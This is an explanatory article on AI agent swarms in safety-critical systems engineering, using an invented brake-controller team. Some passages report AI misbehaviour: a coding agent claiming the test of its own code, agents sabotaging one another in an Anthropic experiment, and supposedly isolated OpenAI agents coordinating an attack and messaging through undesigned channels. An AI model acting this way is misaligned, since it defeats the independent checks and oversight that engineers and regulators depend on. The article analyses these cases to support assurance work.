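# Swarms of AI agents in safety-critical systems engineering: emergence, traceability, accountability and verification

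## Systems engineering and how safety is assured

Systems engineering is the discipline of turning what people need into a whole system, such as an aircraft, a power station or the brakes of a car, that does its job for as long as they use it. *System and SE Definitions*, published by the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), the field's professional body, defines the term to cover a system's use and retirement as well as its creation. INCOSE's members have recently begun to hand parts of this work to artificial intelligence. The June 2026 issue of its magazine, *INSIGHT*, includes an article titled "From Rules to Agentic Swarms". A swarm is a group of AI agents that decide among themselves who does what.

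Some safety-critical systems can kill people when they fail, so someone has to give good reasons for thinking such a system is safe before it enters service. The accepted ways of giving those reasons developed around human engineers, who sign documents, remember why they chose a design and can lose their jobs over a mistake. We need to know what those reasons are before we can judge whether they still hold when a swarm of AI agents has done the work.

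### From need to tested system

Systems engineers largely coordinate the work of others. When users ask for a change and developers object, for instance, systems engineers compare the costs and benefits of the alternatives and look for a version both sides can accept. According to SEBoK's *Systems Engineering Overview*, part of the field's online body of knowledge, manufacturing, funding and general management fall outside the discipline, and software engineering is a separate, neighbouring field.

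Engineers usually draw the process as a letter V, which Forsberg and Mooz proposed in 1991. According to SEBoK's *Vee (V) Model (glossary)* (2025), it begins at the upper left with user needs and ends at the upper right with a user-validated system. Going down the left arm, engineers turn needs into requirements (statements precise enough to check, usually containing the word "shall"), requirements into a design, and the design into specifications for single parts. At the bottom they build the parts and write the code. Going up the right arm, they test each part against its specification, join the parts and test the assemblies, and finally test the whole system against its requirements. Each level of testing checks the work at the same level on the left arm.

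At each step down the V, the team agrees on a version of its documents and freezes it as a baseline, which nobody may then change without formal approval. Fairley, Forsberg and colleagues list the reviews held at these steps in *Vee Life Cycle Model*. One review examines the requirements before detailed design starts, a second examines the preliminary design, and a third, the critical design review, takes place before the team releases the designs for building and coding. In practice, the process is less orderly than the V suggests, and many of the activities repeat. Users should see the product while it is still taking shape, because a team that misunderstands the need at the start will otherwise solve the wrong problem, even if it builds the product well.

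Verification checks that a product meets its specification, while validation checks that the specified product serves its intended use. For NASA, verification means showing by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration that the product meets each "shall" statement. Validation means showing that it does its job in realistic conditions with typical users. The methods can look identical, but the distinction matters because a product can pass every verification test and still fail validation if the requirements left something out.

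### Hazard, risk and the safety case

A system is safety-critical if its failure could cause death, serious damage to property or damage to the environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses this definition and compares the long practice of safety engineers with newer work on the safety of AI models.

A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm under some conditions of the system's surroundings. This definition follows John Thomas's chapter on hazards in the *STPA Handbook*, a manual for one method of hazard analysis. In his example of a nuclear plant, whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends on the wind and the distance to the nearest town. The plant's engineers control neither, but they do control the release, so the release is the hazard. Thomas also warns against listing "brake failure" as a hazard for a car, a mistake that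 beginners make. Brake failure is a possible cause of the hazard, which is a state of the whole vehicle, such as not keeping a safe distance from obstacles. An analyst who starts from the broken part will tend to overlook cases in which every part works and the car still does not stop.

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Engineers first try to remove a hazard altogether, and where they cannot, they make the harm less likely or less severe. Some risk always remains, and British regulation requires it to be "as low as reasonably practicable". Feakins and colleagues explain that this allows the risk's owner, a named person, to stop when they judge that the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain.

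Assurance is justified confidence that a system has a required property, based on evidence that can be inspected. Assurance of safety is set out in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the safety case in 1965, and other industries followed.

Feakins and colleagues argue that a safety case should grow with the system from the first design to decommissioning. They draw a comparison with an aircraft engine, which is safe to deploy because of decisions engineers made throughout its development. Tests such as firing birds into the engine supply only part of the argument. Feakins and colleagues criticise much recent work on AI models for trying to argue from tests alone. They also criticise "paper safety" in safety engineering, where a team writes the case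 afterwards to approve what it has already built. If the history of the work is part of the evidence, changing who does the work changes the evidence, even when the finished product looks the same.

### Why rigour rises with harm

Because careful engineering takes time and money, safety standards sort functions by the harm they could do and require more work on the dangerous ones, such as a car's steering, than on others, such as its radio. The standard for cars, ISO 26262, grades them by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the lowest, to D. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) describes how a team determines the level. The team rates each hazardous event for severity, exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the event would matter) and controllability (how well the people involved could still avert the harm), then uses a table to convert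 the three ratings into a level. For example, an event in the mildest class of severity, with the second-highest exposure and the poorest controllability, is rated A. If its severity were one class higher, it would be rated B. Events below A need only ordinary quality management.

The level then determines which of the standard's requirements and safety measures apply (*Risk Management Core*, 2023). Each requirement inherits the highest level among the requirements above it, a rule that *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) calls a common thread through the whole standard.

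Much of the standard concerns how people work, partly because engineers can estimate failure rates for hardware but not for design mistakes. Electronic parts wear out or break at predictable rates, and at ASIL D the usual target is fewer than ten dangerous random hardware failures in a billion hours of operation. No comparable rate exists for a wrong requirement or a coding error, because such a fault is either present or absent, and if present it is in every car that leaves the factory. Since engineers cannot measure their own undiscovered mistakes, the standard requires working methods that make mistakes rarer and easier to find. A good process is only indirect evidence of a good product, and safety engineers have long argued about integrity levels, but nobody has found a way to do without this inference.

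One of those ways of working is to have somebody other than the author make certain checks. An engineer who has misread a requirement will write the wrong code and then a test that the wrong code passes. Authors also want their work to be finished. ISO 26262 requires different degrees of independence for different checks. For some, a different person is enough, but the person who assesses the functional safety of an ASIL D product must be independent of the responsible department in management, resources and release authority. The standard has a similar rule for hardware and software. Two redundant elements may each carry a lower ASIL than the requirement they share, but only if they are sufficiently independent of each other. In both cases, a second safeguard adds little if the same problem would defeat both safeguards.

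### An invented brake controller

This example and all its numbers are invented. A company is developing a brake-by-wire controller for a passenger car. The car has no hydraulic line between the pedal and the wheels, and no mechanical backup. Sensors measure how far the driver presses the pedal, a computer calculates how much braking to apply, and an electric motor at each wheel clamps the brake. Safety engineers often deal with a fault by switching off the faulty function, but a car travelling at speed needs its brakes, so the design has a second computer and a second power supply.

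The hazard is lost braking, which means the car does not slow down when the driver presses the brake pedal. The company's safety engineer rates it at the top of all three scales, and the table gives ASIL D. The safety goal she derives from the hazard is that the car shall slow down whenever the driver presses the pedal. She then derives a set of requirements from the goal. Requirement R1 is that braking shall begin within 150 milliseconds of pedal input. At 100 kilometres an hour, the car covers a little over four metres in that time.

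A real project would have many such requirements. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018), a study for the US road safety agency, works through the concept phase of ISO 26262 for ordinary hydraulic brakes with the usual electronic aids. It derives eight safety goals and 198 functional safety requirements.

When a human team takes R1 down the V, the safety engineer and the systems engineer first define its terms. "Pedal input" is the moment the pedal has moved three millimetres, and "braking begins" when the pads press on the discs with a stated force. The system architect then allocates 10 milliseconds to the pedal sensor, 20 to the message from sensor to computer, 20 to the computation, 20 to the message to the wheels and 60 to the motors. These add up to 130, with 20 in reserve. *SafetyLens* (2020) describes the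 chain of documents that such a division produces under ISO 26262, from safety goal to functional requirement, then technical requirement, then separate software and hardware requirements. The software requirement under R1 is that the controller shall send its brake command within 20 milliseconds of receiving the pedal signal. A programmer writes a routine that runs every 10 milliseconds and takes at most 6, so a signal that just misses one run waits up to 10 milliseconds for the next, and the command still leaves within 16.

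The team then tests the system, working up the right arm of the V. A tester who did not write the routine works from the requirement and measures how long the routine takes with the processor under its heaviest load. Next, the integration team connects a real pedal, the computer and the wheel motors on a bench, floods the network with other traffic and times the messages. The whole system then goes into a cold chamber with a weak battery, where the team measures the delay from pedal to disc. The slowest run takes 141 milliseconds, so the team has verified R1 under the conditions it chose. Validation comes last, on a test track, where several drivers complain that the car stops late on a wet road. The controller meets R1 every time, but R1 covers only when braking begins, and nobody wrote a requirement for how fast the force must build up. The team returns to the upper left of the V to write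 that requirement.

Suppose that a year later the supplier offers a cheaper motor that needs 85 milliseconds instead of 60, which raises the total to 155. An engineer may approve the motor unless they can find out how the architect divided the time, which would quickly show the problem.

### What a language-model agent is

Any of the people in this story might now use an AI tool. SERC, a research centre that works with the US Department of Defense, reported from its September 2025 workshop that language models speed up the drafting of requirements, architectures and test cases, and that people still have to check the results and remain accountable for them. Google's Gemini, a language model, wrote part of SERC's workshop summary. Language models can also work as agents, which pursue a goal by calling tools, observing the results and deciding the next step. The model itself only takes in and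 produces text, so an ordinary program runs the tools. The program gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a file editor, a compiler or a test bench. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as done or the program reaches a limit. The agent's memory is the text accumulated so far, along with any notes it has saved to files.

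The same input can lead such an agent to different outputs. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and the program normally picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. An operator can set it to choose the most probable fragment every time, which removes most of the variation but often not all of it. Servers process many users' requests together, and the grouping affects how the arithmetic rounds. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally probable fragments ranks higher. Small differences grow in an agent because one changed word can lead to a different search, then a different file, and then a different design. Feakins and colleagues expect many of the quantitative methods of safety engineering to work poorly for systems of this kind. The problem is milder where the agent only helps to build the product, since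 a brake routine it has written is ordinary code that testers can run as often as they like. But they cannot count on getting the same routine if they ask again, or on learning from a second run why the first one went as it did.

### The assessor's questions

Before the brake controller goes into production, an independent assessor visits the company. A human team developed it, so she can read their documents and talk to them. The hazard analysis lists loss of braking and its causes, the architect can explain why he kept 20 milliseconds in reserve, a manager has signed for the remaining risk, and the test reports name different people from those who wrote the code. If agents had written the requirements, code and tests, she would still have to ask what could go wrong, who did what, who is accountable for it, and how it was checked, but she would have fewer people to talk to.

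## What makes a group of agents a swarm

Engineers use "swarm" for several different arrangements, and an assessor needs to know which one she is looking at. Paul Wach, Alejandro Salado and Brad Philipbar distinguish swarms from orchestrated systems in "From Rules to Agentic Swarms", an article in INCOSE's magazine. In an orchestrated system, a designer decides in advance which model hands work to which, and a central planner sends each job along that path. In a swarm, the agents message one another directly, share a memory and settle disagreements by some protocol, and the group does things that nobody scripted. Wach and colleagues concede that orchestration is easier to validate, and describe swarms as "more capable, but harder to assess".

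In an orchestrated pipeline, several agents or models work along a path of hand-offs that a designer fixed beforehand. The agents in a swarm decide as they run who does what and who communicates with whom.

Wach and colleagues also list five characteristics of swarms. The agents specialise, they work in parallel, they share a memory, they have ways of managing dependencies and conflicts, and the group can do more than its members could separately. These characteristics distinguish a swarm from a single agent, but most of them also fit a pipeline, since a designer can easily give specialised agents a shared database and run them in parallel. Only the last, emergent capability, points towards a swarm in particular. Nobody can confirm it until the group has run, so an assessor planning her work needs something she can check earlier.

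### GenGroves and MACQ

Wach and colleagues illustrate the two arrangements with systems of their own. GenGroves, their pipeline, turns an expert's description into a model written in SysML v2, a language for setting out a system's parts, connections and requirements in a form that software can check. Suppose an electrical engineer describes how a vehicle distributes power:

1. A language model acting as orchestrator sends her description to a second model, which drafts the SysML v2.
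2. If she has supplied a sketch, a third model translates that as well, and GenGroves merges the two drafts.
3. A grammar validator, which is an ordinary program, checks the syntax. If it finds an error, the orchestrator can send the draft back with the error message attached.
4. A fourth model turns the valid draft into plain language, and the engineer confirms it or objects.

The grammar validator will reject a file with a missing bracket but accept one with the wrong fuse rating. Only the engineer can catch the wrong rating, and she is reading a summary that another language model wrote. If the summary gives the rating she asked for but the file contains a different one, she will approve a file with the wrong rating.

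Wach and colleagues give only one performance figure for GenGroves. The models that turn SysML v2 into prose scored 91.37% on BERTScore, which measures how closely the words of a text match those of a reference text in meaning. A high score is weak evidence for safety work because a text can match its reference almost everywhere and still have one number wrong, such as 250 milliseconds instead of 150 in requirement R1 of the invented brake controller. *GenGroves* (Wach, 2025), a set of workshop slides, also shows a ranking of three language models on tasks such as writing requirements for a patrol drone. The criteria include clarity, tone and user-friendliness, but not whether the requirements were right. Neither the article nor the slides reports a test of the whole pipeline.

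Wach and colleagues' example of a swarm is MACQ, which helps government agencies buy complex systems. Before a milestone review, where officials decide whether a programme may go on to its next phase, separate agents examine regulatory compliance, technical matters, the schedule and the stakeholders. The compliance agent works from a structured version of the US procurement rules. The agents then combine their findings into one package, which, according to Wach and colleagues, identifies risks that no single agent would have found. They call MACQ work in progress and publish no evaluation of it. It is also unclear whether MACQ meets their own definition of a swarm, because a pipeline that sends the same programme to four agents and merges their reports would fit most of the description of MACQ.

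### A hive of hives

Wach and colleagues see the next step as a "hive of hives", in which several swarms serve one organisation. One might estimate costs while another manages the parts list and a third monitors the supply chain. They would share memory, coordination protocols and an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines terms such as "component" the same way across all the swarms, but a wrong definition in the ontology would also reach all of them. Wach and colleagues write that their own hive of hives comprised sixteen swarms by early 2026, but their table lists fifteen systems and classes ten of those as swarms. They report no measurements for those ten.

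They see no uptake yet beyond their own work. Their table of how far systems engineers lag behind each kind of AI lists single agents as "Beginning now" and swarms as "Not yet started", a judgement based mostly on US national-security organisations. They expect swarms to run on the digital records that these organisations are still building. *Executable Architectures* (Epstein, Phillipbar and Lowe, 2026) describes how the US defence department still exchanges requirements, models and test results through documents and spreadsheets.

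Wach and colleagues have a reason to overstate what swarms can do. Wach is developing most of the systems in the table, and they used one of his hives to help write the article. SERC supported the work and, as it announced in July 2026, curated the magazine issue in which the article appeared. Wach and colleagues have less reason to overstate how hard swarms are to assess, although they call for more research on the subject, so "harder to assess" deserves more weight than "more capable".

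### Cases that test the definition

Many systems that their makers call "multi-agent" are pipelines. *SysTemp* (Bouamra, Poisson and colleagues, 2025), from Siemens and several French institutions, describes one that writes SysML v2, a language that language models write badly because it has fewer than 150 public examples. The first agent extracts the requirements from a description, the second puts them into a template with correct syntax, and the third fills in the details. The fourth runs a parser, an ordinary program that checks grammar, and returns any errors to the third agent, which tries again. These last two agents may repeat the exchange several times, but the designer knows before the run which agent will pass what to which. A single language model acts as all four agents, with different instructions for each. In five test cases about bicycles and their parts, the output had no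 syntax errors in four cases with the template and in one without it. Bouamra and colleagues did not test whether the resulting SysML models meant what the user wanted.

The real system most like a brake-controller team is also a pipeline. *Multi-Agent LLM Architecture for Systems Engineering Automation* (Padubrin, Kulzer and Guerocak, 2026) presents agents for automotive work that structure requirements, check them for compliance, and write code and tests. Its abstract mentions initial evaluations and a significant saving of effort but gives no figures. Engineers can approve, reject or change the results at checkpoints. These checkpoints depend on the fixed path, because a company can place a reviewer between coding and testing only if it knows that work will pass from one to the other.

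Anthropic's C compiler project was a much freer arrangement. In early 2026, sixteen copies of the company's Claude model spent two weeks writing a compiler, which translates a program into instructions that a processor can run. Carlini explains in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, his account of the project, that no agent was in charge. An agent claimed a task by writing a small file, named after the task, into a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, git, the software that kept the shared code, forced the second to pick another. After doing the work, the agent merged it with everyone else's changes and deleted its file, and a loop with no end condition then started a fresh session. Carlini assigned a few special jobs, such as removing duplicate code and writing documentation, and otherwise left each agent to choose what to do next.

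Over nearly 2,000 sessions costing just under $20,000, the agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can compile the Linux operating system for three families of processor. It still uses parts of GCC, a long-established compiler, for some steps, and the programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimisations switched off.

GCC also served as a reference for locating the agents' errors. When the agents first tried to compile the Linux kernel, all sixteen hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then wrote a test program that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel failed to run, the fault had to involve the files in the smaller group, so different agents could look for different bugs. He found that the tests had to be nearly perfect, because the agents would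 otherwise solve the wrong problem, and he spent most of his effort on the tests and the agents' working environment. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison (2026) reports on a review by Chris Lattner, a veteran compiler designer, who was generally impressed. One point Willison draws from it is that design and stewardship matter more once AI has automated the implementation.

The hypothetical brake company probably could not copy this method. Carlini could compare the agents' work with a finished compiler as often as he liked, but the company has no finished controller that it knows to be right for its car.

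The older meaning of "swarm" comes from flocks of birds and colonies of ants. *LLM-Powered Swarms* (Rahman, Schranz and Hayat, 2025) lists the principles of such swarms as decentralisation, simplicity, emergence and scalability. Its main example, a simulation called Boids, produces a flock from three rules: each bird keeps clear of its nearest neighbours, moves towards their average position and matches their average velocity. Swarm robotics follows similar principles. *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (2025) cites the Kilobots, which are small, simple robots, and describes the usual limits as local sensing and minimal communication.

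A swarm like a flock of Boids is decentralised, and its overall behaviour is emergent, but an engineer can write its rules on one page and reproduce a simulated flight by restarting the flock from the same positions. A group of language-model agents has no such short set of rules, and its members are complex, so methods that work for Boids may not work for it.

Software named "Swarm" does not necessarily produce a swarm either. OpenAI's Swarm framework lets a developer give each agent a task and a prompt, and the result could easily be a pipeline. *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* (2026) reserves the term "swarm intelligence" for pooling many independent estimates to get a more accurate one. Wach and colleagues treat conversation between members as the mark of a swarm, but that conversation could undermine the pooling by making the estimates less independent.

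### A matter of degree

Many arrangements lie between a fixed path and complete freedom. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compared several on the same tasks. In one, a coordinating agent assigned roles to all the others. In another, the agents worked in a fixed order, and each read the finished work of those before it before choosing its own role or sitting out. In the freest, all the agents chose at the same time, guided only by a record of roles from past tasks.

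With eight agents, the fixed order with free roles scored 0.72 on a quality scale from 0.25 to 1, the coordinator scored 0.64 and the freest arrangement scored 0.50. Dochkina's explanation is that agents choosing at the same moment duplicate roles because they cannot see one another's choices. With sixteen agents and a stronger model, the fixed order again beat the coordinator, by 14%. Across the experiments, groups of eight agents invented 5,006 different roles.

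These scores come from a single-author preprint, and another language model awarded them. The tasks, such as planning a company's move to a new security system, had no test that could prove an answer wrong. The scores still count against a general claim that swarms are more capable, because the arrangement that gave agents the most freedom did worst of the three. Carlini's compiler is impressive, but it does not support the claim because he did not give a pipeline the same task.

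The best arrangement in Dochkina's comparison is neither a pipeline nor a swarm, because a designer fixed the order and the agents picked the roles. An assessor can therefore ask what is known before the run starts, rather than whether the group is a swarm. She can ask which agents can pass work or messages to which others, which is called the communication graph. With the graph, she can list every hand-off and decide which ones need a check. She can also ask which agent does which job, because otherwise she cannot tell whether the agent that writes a piece of code will also test it. Finally, she can ask what ends the run. If the group stops when its tests pass, she knows that the work passed them, but she doesn't know this if the group stops when the money runs out.

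She should base the answers on what the software enforces. If the coding agent's messaging tool can reach every other agent, an instruction to write only to the testing agent is weak evidence of who it will message.

| System | Who communicates with whom | Who does what | What ends the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SysTemp | Known | Known | Known: the parser finds no errors |
| GenGroves | Known | Known | Partly known: a valid draft, with no published limit on retries |
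| Padubrin and colleagues' pipeline | Known | Known | Partly known: engineers can approve or reject results |
| Dochkina's fixed order | Known | Agents choose | Known: the last agent has its turn |
| Boids | Rule known, links change in flight | Known: all alike | Known: a set number of steps |
| MACQ | Not published | Known | Not published |
| C compiler | Partly known: through the shared code | Partly known: some jobs assigned | No end condition |

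Boids does well in this table, but nobody can tell what shape the flock will take just by reading its three rules. The assessor can learn from good answers what she needs to examine, but she still has to do the examination.

### Development swarms and operational swarms

A development swarm produces or checks engineering artefacts such as requirements, models, code and tests. An operational swarm is part of the system in use, such as a group of drones that divide up a search area. The C compiler came from a development swarm. Once the agents stop work, people can freeze the code, read it and test it for months before anyone relies on it. There is no such pause with an operational swarm, because the behaviour that has to be safe is the agents' decisions, which take effect at once.

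Speed also matters far more in operation than in development. Rahman and colleagues rebuilt Boids so that a language model computed each of the three rules for each bird. Thirty trials with three birds and five steps each needed 1,350 prompts and took 1,054 seconds. The ordinary program took 3.5 seconds, and its flock held together better. The language model's time works out at about seven seconds a step, which hardly matters for a development swarm, but a drone flying at 10 metres a second would cover 70 metres in that time. Faster models and parallel calls would shorten the delay. A more sensible design would leave steering to conventional software and use the language model only for slower decisions, such as which drone searches which field.

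One product can involve both kinds of swarm. For example, a development swarm might write the software for a fleet of drones that also carry agents. Engineers would then have to assure both the code the swarm wrote and what the agents on the drones may do in the air.

### An invented team for the brake controller

This team and the controller it works on are invented. The company assigns five agents to the project, all running on the same language model with different instructions. The requirements agent breaks the safety goal and R1 down into hardware and software requirements. The design agent chooses the architecture and divides up the 150 milliseconds. The coding agent writes the routines, the testing agent writes and runs the tests, and the safety-case agent assembles the safety case. The human safety engineer still rates the hazard and writes the safety goal, and a manager still signs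 the release.

The company first runs the team as a pipeline, with an engineer approving the work at each hand-off. This is slow because four agents often wait for the fifth, so the company turns the team into a development swarm. All five agents now read and write the same repository. Any of them can message any other, claim an open task or start a helper agent. The run ends when every test passes and the safety-case agent reports no gaps, or when the budget runs out.

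The assessor asks her questions before the next run. Nobody can tell her which agent will message which, because the software allows every combination. The company has a rule for ending the run, but the rule depends on tests that the agents write. When she asks about roles, the project manager shows her a plan in which the testing agent tests everything the coding agent writes. She asks what would stop the coding agent from claiming a test, and he has to look it up before telling her that nothing would. In the log of the previous night's run, they find that the testing agent had forty tests waiting and that the coding agent had claimed one of them. That test was for the routine that sends the brake command, which the coding agent had written the same afternoon.

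## Emergent behaviour among agents

The coding agent in the invented brake team surprised the project manager when it claimed the task of testing its own routine. The assessor had seen that this could happen because she had asked what the software allowed. Engineers often call such behaviour emergent, but the word should mean more than that somebody failed to predict it, since an assessor can find some behaviour by reading the software and other behaviour only by running the agents together.

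### Weak emergence

Following the philosopher Mark Bedau, the survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) divides emergence into three kinds. Nominal emergence is any property that a whole has but its parts cannot have, such as a car's stopping distance. It is everywhere in engineering and causes no special difficulty. Strong emergence would be a property of the whole that is irreducible, even in principle, to the parts and their interactions. Philosophers dispute whether it exists, and a safety case does not need the concept. Weak emergence is the kind that matters for swarms.

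*Situating Agent-Based Modelling in Population Health Research* (2020) quotes Bedau's 1997 definition of weak emergence. A large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if and only if it follows from the rules governing the system's parts and the system's external conditions, "but only by simulation". The parts and their surroundings fully determine the state, but no formula gives it directly, so finding it requires working through the steps.

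Bedau's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to their neighbours. A living cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. The rules are deterministic, but for many starting patterns the only way to tell whether they will die out is to run them. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) calls this computational irreducibility and treats it as an objective fact about a system. According to a view quoted in *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021), even a superhumanly fast calculator would have to simulate the system. The paper adds that whether this view is right depends on which formal theories the observer may use.

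Some writers tie emergence to surprise. *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence* (2022) defines weakly emergent phenomena as those that may surprise an observer at first sight but are easy to explain afterwards. This definition works poorly for assurance because a novice and an experienced engineer could read the same log and disagree about whether it contained anything emergent.

Bedau's definition also separates weakly emergent behaviour from two familiar kinds of error, component faults and interface errors, because engineers cannot find it by testing each part alone or by comparing specifications. Testing a part alone can reveal a component fault, in which that part breaks its own specification. Comparing specifications can reveal an interface error, in which every part meets its specification but the specifications do not fit together.

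The definition is harder to apply to language-model agents. Their output varies, so a single run shows only one possible group behaviour, and engineers need many runs to learn how often each occurs. Simulating a swarm faithfully means running the same models with the same tools again, whereas the Game of Life runs on any laptop. It is also very hard to prove that a swarm's behaviour could not be predicted without running it. For an experiment, a fairer question is whether an engineer could have found the behaviour by testing each agent alone and checking what the agents had agreed to exchange.

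### Three times sixty

This case is invented, like the rest of the brake example. Three helper agents start work before anyone has divided up R1's 150 milliseconds. One handles the pedal sensor and its message to the computer, the second handles the computation, and the third handles the message to the wheels and the motors. Each assumes that its part may use 60 milliseconds, writes that figure into a specification and tests against it. All the tests pass, but the three specifications together allow 180 milliseconds, which is 30 more than R1 does. At 100 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 80 centimetres in those 30 milliseconds.

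This is an interface error rather than a component fault, because every part meets its specification but the whole fails. Engineers have long caught such errors by keeping a budget, a table with a row for each part and a total at the bottom. A few lines of code can add up the rows linked to R1 after every change and reject any total above 150. The company does not have to rerun the agents or run the brake software. The failure is not emergent, because it can be predicted without a simulation by multiplying 60 by three.

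### A bias that no single agent has

A budget works because each part's contribution can be added up. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) reports a group preference that no test of a single agent revealed. The experimenters took 24 copies of one language model and repeatedly paired two at random. Each agent picked a name, a single letter, from a list. If the names matched, both agents gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. An agent could see only its own last five games. Its instructions did not mention a wider population, and nothing rewarded the group for agreeing.

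Populations of all four models that Ashery and colleagues tested still settled on a single name when the list had ten names. Three of the models did so by round 15. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement.

A simple mathematical model of the game predicts that the agents will agree. It is harder to explain which name they agree on, because the names are equally good and each should win about equally often, yet some won far more often than others. This was partly because some models favoured certain names before their first game. Ashery and colleagues therefore cut the list to two names, Q and M, between which single agents with no history showed no significant preference, but the populations still leaned towards one of them.

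Their figures for one model, Llama 3.1, show how the preference arose:

1. An agent with no history chose M 50.8% of the time in 10,000 trials, which chance alone could explain.
2. In its second game, the agent nearly always kept a name that had matched and dropped one that had not. Averaged over the four possible histories, it chose M 48.7% of the time, still no clear preference.
3. In its third game, the average over the eight likeliest histories rose to 56.3%.

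The agents responded differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 84.8% of the time. After the same history with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. This advantage for M led more agents to remember matches on M, which made them more likely to play it again, until the whole population played M.

This experiment comes closest to weak emergence of those described here. Someone who tested the agents individually before they played would have judged them all neutral. The interface was a single letter, so a vague specification could not have caused the result. An engineer with a full table of how an agent responds to every history could work out which name would win only by simulating the games, even if she did it on paper.

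Some agreements were also easier to overturn than others. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always chose the other name and counted how many were needed to convert the rest. Depending on the model and the name, the share needed ranged from 2% of the population, about one agent in 48, to 67%. Populations of Llama 3.1 agents that initially agreed on the weaker name abandoned it even when none of these agents were added.

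The experiment differed greatly from engineering work. The agents had no engineering requirements to consult and no product to test, all the agents in a population were copies of one model, and the models are now old. It shows that a group of language-model agents can acquire a preference in this way, but not how often teams of agents do so in practice.

An invented example shows how such a preference could matter for brakes. In R1, the delay starts when the driver moves the pedal. In the software requirement under R1, it starts when the computer receives the pedal signal, which the original budget puts 30 milliseconds later. An agent asked on its own to report a delay picks each starting point about half the time. As the agents exchange timing figures, they settle on the computer's starting point and use it for R1 as well. The budget for R1 then totals 140 milliseconds and its rows are consistent,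 but the real delay from pedal to disc is 170 milliseconds. Adding up the rows again would not reveal the error, because none of them includes the missing 30 milliseconds.

The testing agent might miss the error because it now uses the same clock as the other agents, but a person who timed the brakes from pedal to disc would find it. A development swarm's mistakes are at least in files that people can examine before anyone drives the car.

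### From safe agents to an unsafe group

"A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents," write Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from Australia's Gradient Institute that also lists six ways such groups fail. The claim rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Engineers judge an agent safe from its behaviour in a limited range of surroundings.
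2. In a group, the output of the other agents is part of an agent's surroundings, and that output depends on everything the group has done so far.
3. An agent that behaves well in the surroundings engineers tested may behave badly in others.
4. Some harms come from a combination of outputs that are each acceptable alone.

Engineers therefore cannot infer the safety of a group from the safety of its members. Other agents may push an agent outside the range in which engineers tested it, much as Ashery and colleagues' neutral agents acquired a preference by playing a few games. Even if every agent behaves exactly as it did in testing, the combined results may be harmful, as in the 180-millisecond case.

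*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an article by Anderson from the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a real case in which a hacking group split an espionage campaign into tasks that looked harmless and gave them to separate copies of Anthropic's Claude. The case shows that tasks that look harmless separately can be harmful in combination, but it is not an example of emergence because people planned the division.

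Anderson also describes an experiment at Anthropic in which agents shared a codebase and had instructions to convert it to different programming languages. Each instruction was ordinary, but the agents often went to extremes to carry out their own, including sabotaging other agents. Anyone who had read the instructions side by side would have seen the conflict, but would have found it much harder to foresee how the agents would respond.

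Testing agents one by one would be insufficient even if an agent counted as safe only when it behaved well in any surroundings, whatever the other agents sent it. No practical set of tests could establish that an agent meets this standard, and agents that met it could still be harmful in combination. It follows that somebody has to examine the group as a group, but not that swarms are unsafe or even less safe than single agents.

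A conventional system can fail even when every part works, as when a car with no faulty parts fails to stop. In a swarm of AI agents, the interactions behind such failures are harder to examine.

The interface document for an ordinary pedal sensor specifies the signal's range, its units and how often it arrives. The computer receiving the signal can reject anything else, and engineers can test each kind of permitted value. Agents use open-ended language, so it is impossible to list everything they might exchange. An agent might report a delay, redefine "pedal input" or give a reason for skipping a test, and the agent receiving the message has no list of permitted meanings to check it against. Making the agents fill in forms with fixed fields would restore much of the old control but remove some of the freedom for which the company chose a swarm. Emergent behaviour can still arise without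 open-ended language, as it did among Ashery and colleagues' agents, which exchanged only single letters.

Agents can also communicate through channels that nobody designed. In a conventional system, heat, vibration and stray electrical signals can connect parts that designers meant to keep apart, but engineers understand the physics and test for these connections. The brake company's agents share a repository, and any file in it could carry a message. Anderson recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents that the company meant to isolate from one another coordinated on a large scale to attack another company, Hugging Face. A communication graph drawn from the design documents may therefore omit connections that the agents use.

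Human engineers also use open-ended language and talk informally. Standards such as ISO 26262 allow for this by requiring reviews and independence between departments. For software components, they rely instead on defined interfaces, which let engineers test the parts separately. An agent is a component that communicates like a person, so neither approach fits it without changes.

### Measuring synergy

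Ashery and colleagues detected a group effect by comparing single agents with populations. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) aimed to measure how far a group's behaviour depends on its members in combination. Ten agents each proposed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's numbers, did not know how many others there were, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

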